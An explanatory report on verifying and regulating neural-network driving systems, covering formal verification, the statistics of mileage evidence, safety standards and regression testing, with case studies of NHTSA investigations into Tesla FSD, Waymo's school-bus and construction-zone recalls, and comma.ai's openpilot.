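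The verification program Reluplex was tested on 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. It proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "no conflict" when an intruder was straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, within set ranges of distance, angle and speed. For another property, it found a counterexample in which a network gave a turning advisory that the designers had ruled out. Some checks ran out of time.

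These proofs cover how the network responds to its inputs. They don't show that the aircraft's sensors measure the intruder's position correctly, or that a series of individually correct advisories keeps two aircraft apart.

Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are much faster. They calculate a range for each unit's output and split cases only where the ranges are too wide to settle the question. The ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation drops information about how the units depend on each other. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, a simple range calculation for $x-x$ gives −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0.

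Verification methods can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but usually only for tiny changes to one given image, such as two of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Fog can change a pixel by a hundred levels. A proof about fog would need a mathematical description of every foggy image that matters, and nobody has a complete one. Driving networks like the one in FSD version 15 are also far larger than the networks these methods can handle. Verification is therefore more practical for small controllers and safety rules with measured inputs than for a complete camera-based driving system.

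### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The US investigation of Tesla's FSD concerns several of these defences in cars on public roads. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024 after four Teslas crashed after entering areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimates that 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

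On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and the estimate had risen to 3.2 million vehicles. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also lists six recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect is in the system that should detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla developed this system in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

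Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The Associated Press reported this as meaning that the three crashes would not have occurred, which is a stronger claim than NHTSA's wording. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated detector, and in March it did not know which cars had the update.

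Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The crash count also depends on how recently FSD must have been on for a crash to be included. NHTSA now asks about every crash in poor visibility in which FSD was on at any time in the preceding 15 seconds. Tesla's own safety report uses five seconds, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), so it would leave out a crash in fog that happened eight seconds after the system handed over control.

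In a letter of 2 July 2026, the agency asked Tesla for information that would help to explain the crashes. It requested the sizes of the detector's training, validation and test sets, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust each contains. It also asked about thresholds, missed detections, the delay between detection and alert, and an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The answers were due by 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

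Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which covers a separate FSD investigation. The company also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim. Tesla began to release FSD version 15 in November 2026 and says that it handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but it has not explained what it compared or how, so the figure doesn't show whether the system has improved in fog.

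The public record doesn't establish which part of the training or sensing was at fault. The cameras may not have captured enough detail, the detector may have been trained on too few foggy examples, or its threshold may have been too high. In some crashes, an earlier or clearer alert might have been enough to prevent the crash. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because nearly all of the 55 documents then in the public file were redacted or requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA could still close the case without finding a defect. A Digital Trends timeline that runs to mid-October 2026 lists no recall or closure in the visibility investigation.

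## Deciding on release and correcting faults found on the road

Tests cover only the situations someone chose to include. Before releasing a driving system, a developer also needs evidence about how often it fails in ordinary traffic, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a way to correct faults the tests missed. Driving on public roads provides the most direct evidence, but it takes a great many miles to draw any conclusion about deaths.

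### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives $N$ miles without a death. If each mile carries an independent chance $p$ of one, the probability of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%. Setting $e^{-pN} = 0.05$ gives $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 becomes 4.7 if the fleet has one fatal crash instead of none, and 6.3 if it has two.

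US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive $3/(1.2\times10^{-8})$, or 250 million miles, without a death. Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016) because they used an earlier, lower rate of 1.09. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles.

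A clean record of that length shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than average. Estimating its death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count $n$ is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{n}$. At the 2024 rate, that would require 8 billion miles of driving.

Fleets have grown since 2016. When NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo in October 2025, it noted that the company's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, driving 250 million miles takes 125 weeks, but the software changes much sooner. Waymo began to replace one August 2025 release after about seven weeks of wide use, in which the fleet would drive about 14 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, the upper limit on that release's death rate would be 21 per 100 million miles, about 18 times the national average. Miles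 driven with older versions count as evidence about a new version only if it drives much like the old ones.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a developer can compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers much earlier than its fatal crashes. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Those figures come without a mileage or a description of the comparison group.

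A study by Waymo's researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It used police crash records and estimates of miles driven to compare Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though the second figure is based on very few crashes. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

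The evidence for fewer injuries on city streets is therefore fairly good, although Waymo chose the benchmark. The 2025 study doesn't cover freeways, where the company later had some of its most serious problems.

Raw crash counts are much less useful. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the rate per million miles was falling. NHTSA also collects crash reports from all developers. Espeland (2026), who presented NHTSA's statistics on 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles, stated that they support no safety claims. Her count includes a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, while Tesla's safety report uses a 5-second window, so even the counts are hard to compare.

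An average can also hide a specific fault. When Waymo was asked in December 2025 about its cars passing stopped school buses, it cited a fivefold reduction in injury-related crashes (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). But none of the school bus incidents had caused a collision, so they couldn't affect a crash comparison.

The record also contains little about how Waymo trained its networks. In its questions to the company, NHTSA defined the system under investigation as all software, hardware and data, on or off the vehicle, that contribute to its operation. That includes lidar, maps, hand-written safety rules, remote staff and the choice of where to operate. A better loss function might have contributed to the low injury rate, as might other choices, such as avoiding a difficult junction.

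### Safety cases and standards

Developers can bring these kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the earlier example of a shuttle limited to 12 mapped streets, one claim might be that it will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. Developers divide this into smaller claims about how early the cameras detect the person, how fast the shuttle drives past parked cars and how hard it can brake. Each claim needs evidence, such as detection results from streets outside the training data and brake tests on wet roads. If the detection tests took place at noon and the shuttle runs until dusk, a reviewer can see that the detection claim lacks support.

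ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of three standards especially relevant to a model trained on recordings. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when low sun blinds a working camera. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The search continues after release because vehicles will encounter scenarios that nobody thought of.

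ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and treats a dataset much like an engineered part. Developers specify what the data must contain, check the labels, look for gaps, and keep the data suitable as conditions change. They also monitor the system in use. If they retrain the model, they have to consider which earlier evidence still applies.

UL 4600 sets out what an autonomous vehicle's safety case should contain. It lists topics, including training data, unfamiliar situations and software changes, that developers must address or give a reason for leaving out. It also calls for measurements on the road that can show when an assumption in the safety case is false. If the shuttle's developers assumed that it would lose sight of a pedestrian less than once in 10,000 encounters, they would have to keep counting these failures on the road to check the assumed rate.

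None of the three specifies a training error below which a car is safe, or how many miles are enough. A developer can follow them and still make a poor argument, so a lot depends on who reviews the argument.

### Who decides

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations must approve a type of vehicle before its maker may sell it. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance, and Tesla considers FSD partly incompatible with it. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which would require a safety case, audits of the maker's safety management and reporting of incidents after release. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations planned to vote on the draft in June. If adopted then, the regulation would normally enter into force in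 January 2027.

The US has no comparable approval before sale. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and none of those standards tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA acts mainly after release, when it investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. States can require their own permits, as California does for driverless cars.

### What retraining can break

A recall of driving software usually means an update, and an update can cause new faults. Retraining a network can change its behavior anywhere, because most of its parameters affect many outputs, whereas changing a hand-written rule for following distance leaves the code for reading traffic lights the same. After fine-tuning, for example, the planner PlanTF failed most of the scenarios it had passed before.

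Developers therefore run regression tests. They keep a fixed library of scenarios, including one or more for every fault found earlier, and run the old and new versions on all of them. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 200 scenarios and the new one fails 10. The failure rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the two versions ran on separate random samples of scenarios, the standard error of the gain is

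$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 10.1 points. It just includes zero, so the result is not quite conclusive. With 400 scenarios for each version and the same failure rates, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the gain would be clear.

Running both versions on the same 200 scenarios gives more information, because developers can see which results changed. If the new version fixed ten failures and caused none, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. If it fixed 18 and caused eight, the total is still ten failures, but the evidence for an improvement is weak, because a result this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The release decision should also depend on what the eight new faults are, since eight unnecessary stops may be acceptable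 where a single missed pedestrian is not.

Even if the new version passes all 200 scenarios, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 1.5%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week would commit 15 violations a week. The test scenarios must also differ from those developers used to make the fix, or the new version may have memorized them.

### Staged release and rollback

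Since no test library is complete, developers release an update to a few cars first. Suppose a new fault occurs on average once in 100,000 miles, and 50 cars drive a total of 10,000 miles a day. The fault has a 95% chance of appearing within 30 days. If 3,000 cars received the update at once, the fault would occur about six times a day. The first cars must also meet the conditions in which faults might appear. For example, a trial in July, when most schools are closed, would show little about how the update handles school buses.

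If a fault appears after an update, the developer can restore the previous version, which is called rollback. Rollback quickly removes a fault that the update introduced, but it also brings back every fault that the update corrected. If the maps or sensors have changed in the meantime, the old version also needs new tests.

Releasing updates in stages delays good ones as much as bad ones. Waymo began installing its school-bus fix on 5 November 2025 and had it on all its cars by 17 November. Police issued one citation for the old fault on 14 November.

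### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars stopped for such buses and then drove on. The software had long moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and the car moved off.

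The new method may well have predicted traffic better on average. The fault came from its interaction with an older feature. Testing prediction error alone would not have revealed the fault, but a closed-loop regression test with a stopped school bus might have.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. The company decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, by which time all 3,067 vehicles had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

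Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Austin's school district disagreed that the problem was solved. CBS News reported that the district had recorded a twentieth violation by 1 December, after the fix. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and says the company refused.

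One later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its stop arms out. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Retraining the driving model to stop would not have helped, because the car had already stopped. A fix would have to change how the system uses the assistant's answer, or how assistants decide.

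On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents identified in its original inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which every car had the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

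A majority of incidents after the fix proves that the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the query came almost a year later. If, say, 40 of 100 incidents fell in those nine weeks and 60 in the following 50, incidents per week would have dropped by almost three quarters. NHTSA's notice doesn't give the actual split. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because police don't cite every violation, and the first known event in the company's own recall report led to no citation. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March.

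The public record doesn't show whether Waymo retrained a model or wrote a rule. The recall report states only that the software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. Engineers could have achieved that with one line of code, new training examples or both. The difference matters because a rule that depends on recognizing the bus fails if the software doesn't recognize it, while a retrained model could have new faults elsewhere.

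### Waymo and the construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

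The company gives two possible causes: the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognize the construction zone. The remedy addresses both and also makes the car slow down when it might be in one. Slowing on suspicion is sensible because a false alarm then does less harm than it would if the car stopped. Again, the report doesn't distinguish between retraining the software and adding new rules. It also lists changes outside the car, such as better identification of planned closures and more help from remote staff.

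The fix was still under development when the recall became public in June, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. According to a later version of the recall report, the first updates were on 16 June and the return to freeways was on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in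 its other markets too. It continues to test there with trained staff behind the wheel. The ban will last until the company shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

These events also show that the rule of three's assumption of independent trials is weak here. Of the 16 cars that entered construction zones, 15 did so on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. If a hundred cars pass one closure correctly, that is closer to one successful trial than to a hundred, and a million clean miles on open freeway are almost no evidence of how the cars handle closures.

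In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that in three cases Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. He doubts the company's process for validating such fixes. One of the cases was a recall over flooded roads. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow for deep water on faster roads but not stop. The November incidents, which happened after Koopman wrote, strengthen his argument. He also asks whether a move to end-to-end learning has made faults harder to correct. That is plausible, since a network has no single line of code to repair, but the recall reports don't contain enough detail to tell.

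### comma.ai and software that the maker doesn't control

Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them within two weeks. The company comma.ai sells a device that drivers install in their own cars and have to supervise. The device runs openpilot, the open-source software whose lane-keeping model Gao and colleagues retrained in their experiments.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into comma.ai's openpilot on 21 September 2026, covering an estimated 30,000 devices, after five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The agency has confirmed that openpilot was on in several of the crashes and suspects that it may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. The inquiry is preliminary, and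 NHTSA has not found a defect.

In a fatal crash in Louisiana in February, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). NHTSA must establish which hardware and software each car was using. comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the system's performance and that drivers must always be ready to take over.

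TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma's self-driving kit after a string of crashes* gives the company's total as 402 million miles. Three deaths over that distance would be about 0.75 per 100 million miles, well below the national average. We can conclude very little from this comparison because a human was supervising the system, many of the miles were probably on highways, where deaths per mile are lower, and NHTSA may not know of every crash.

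Makers may not know about crashes involving their own systems. After investigating crashes of cars with Ford's BlueCruise assistance system, the NTSB criticized the lack of federal rules on data recording and makers' poor awareness of crashes with partial automation (*Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02*, 2026). Tesla had the same problem in the visibility investigation. Once a fault is known, comma.ai can retrain its model, test it and release a corrected version, but its tests don't cover versions that other people have modified, and those people decide whether to adopt the correction.
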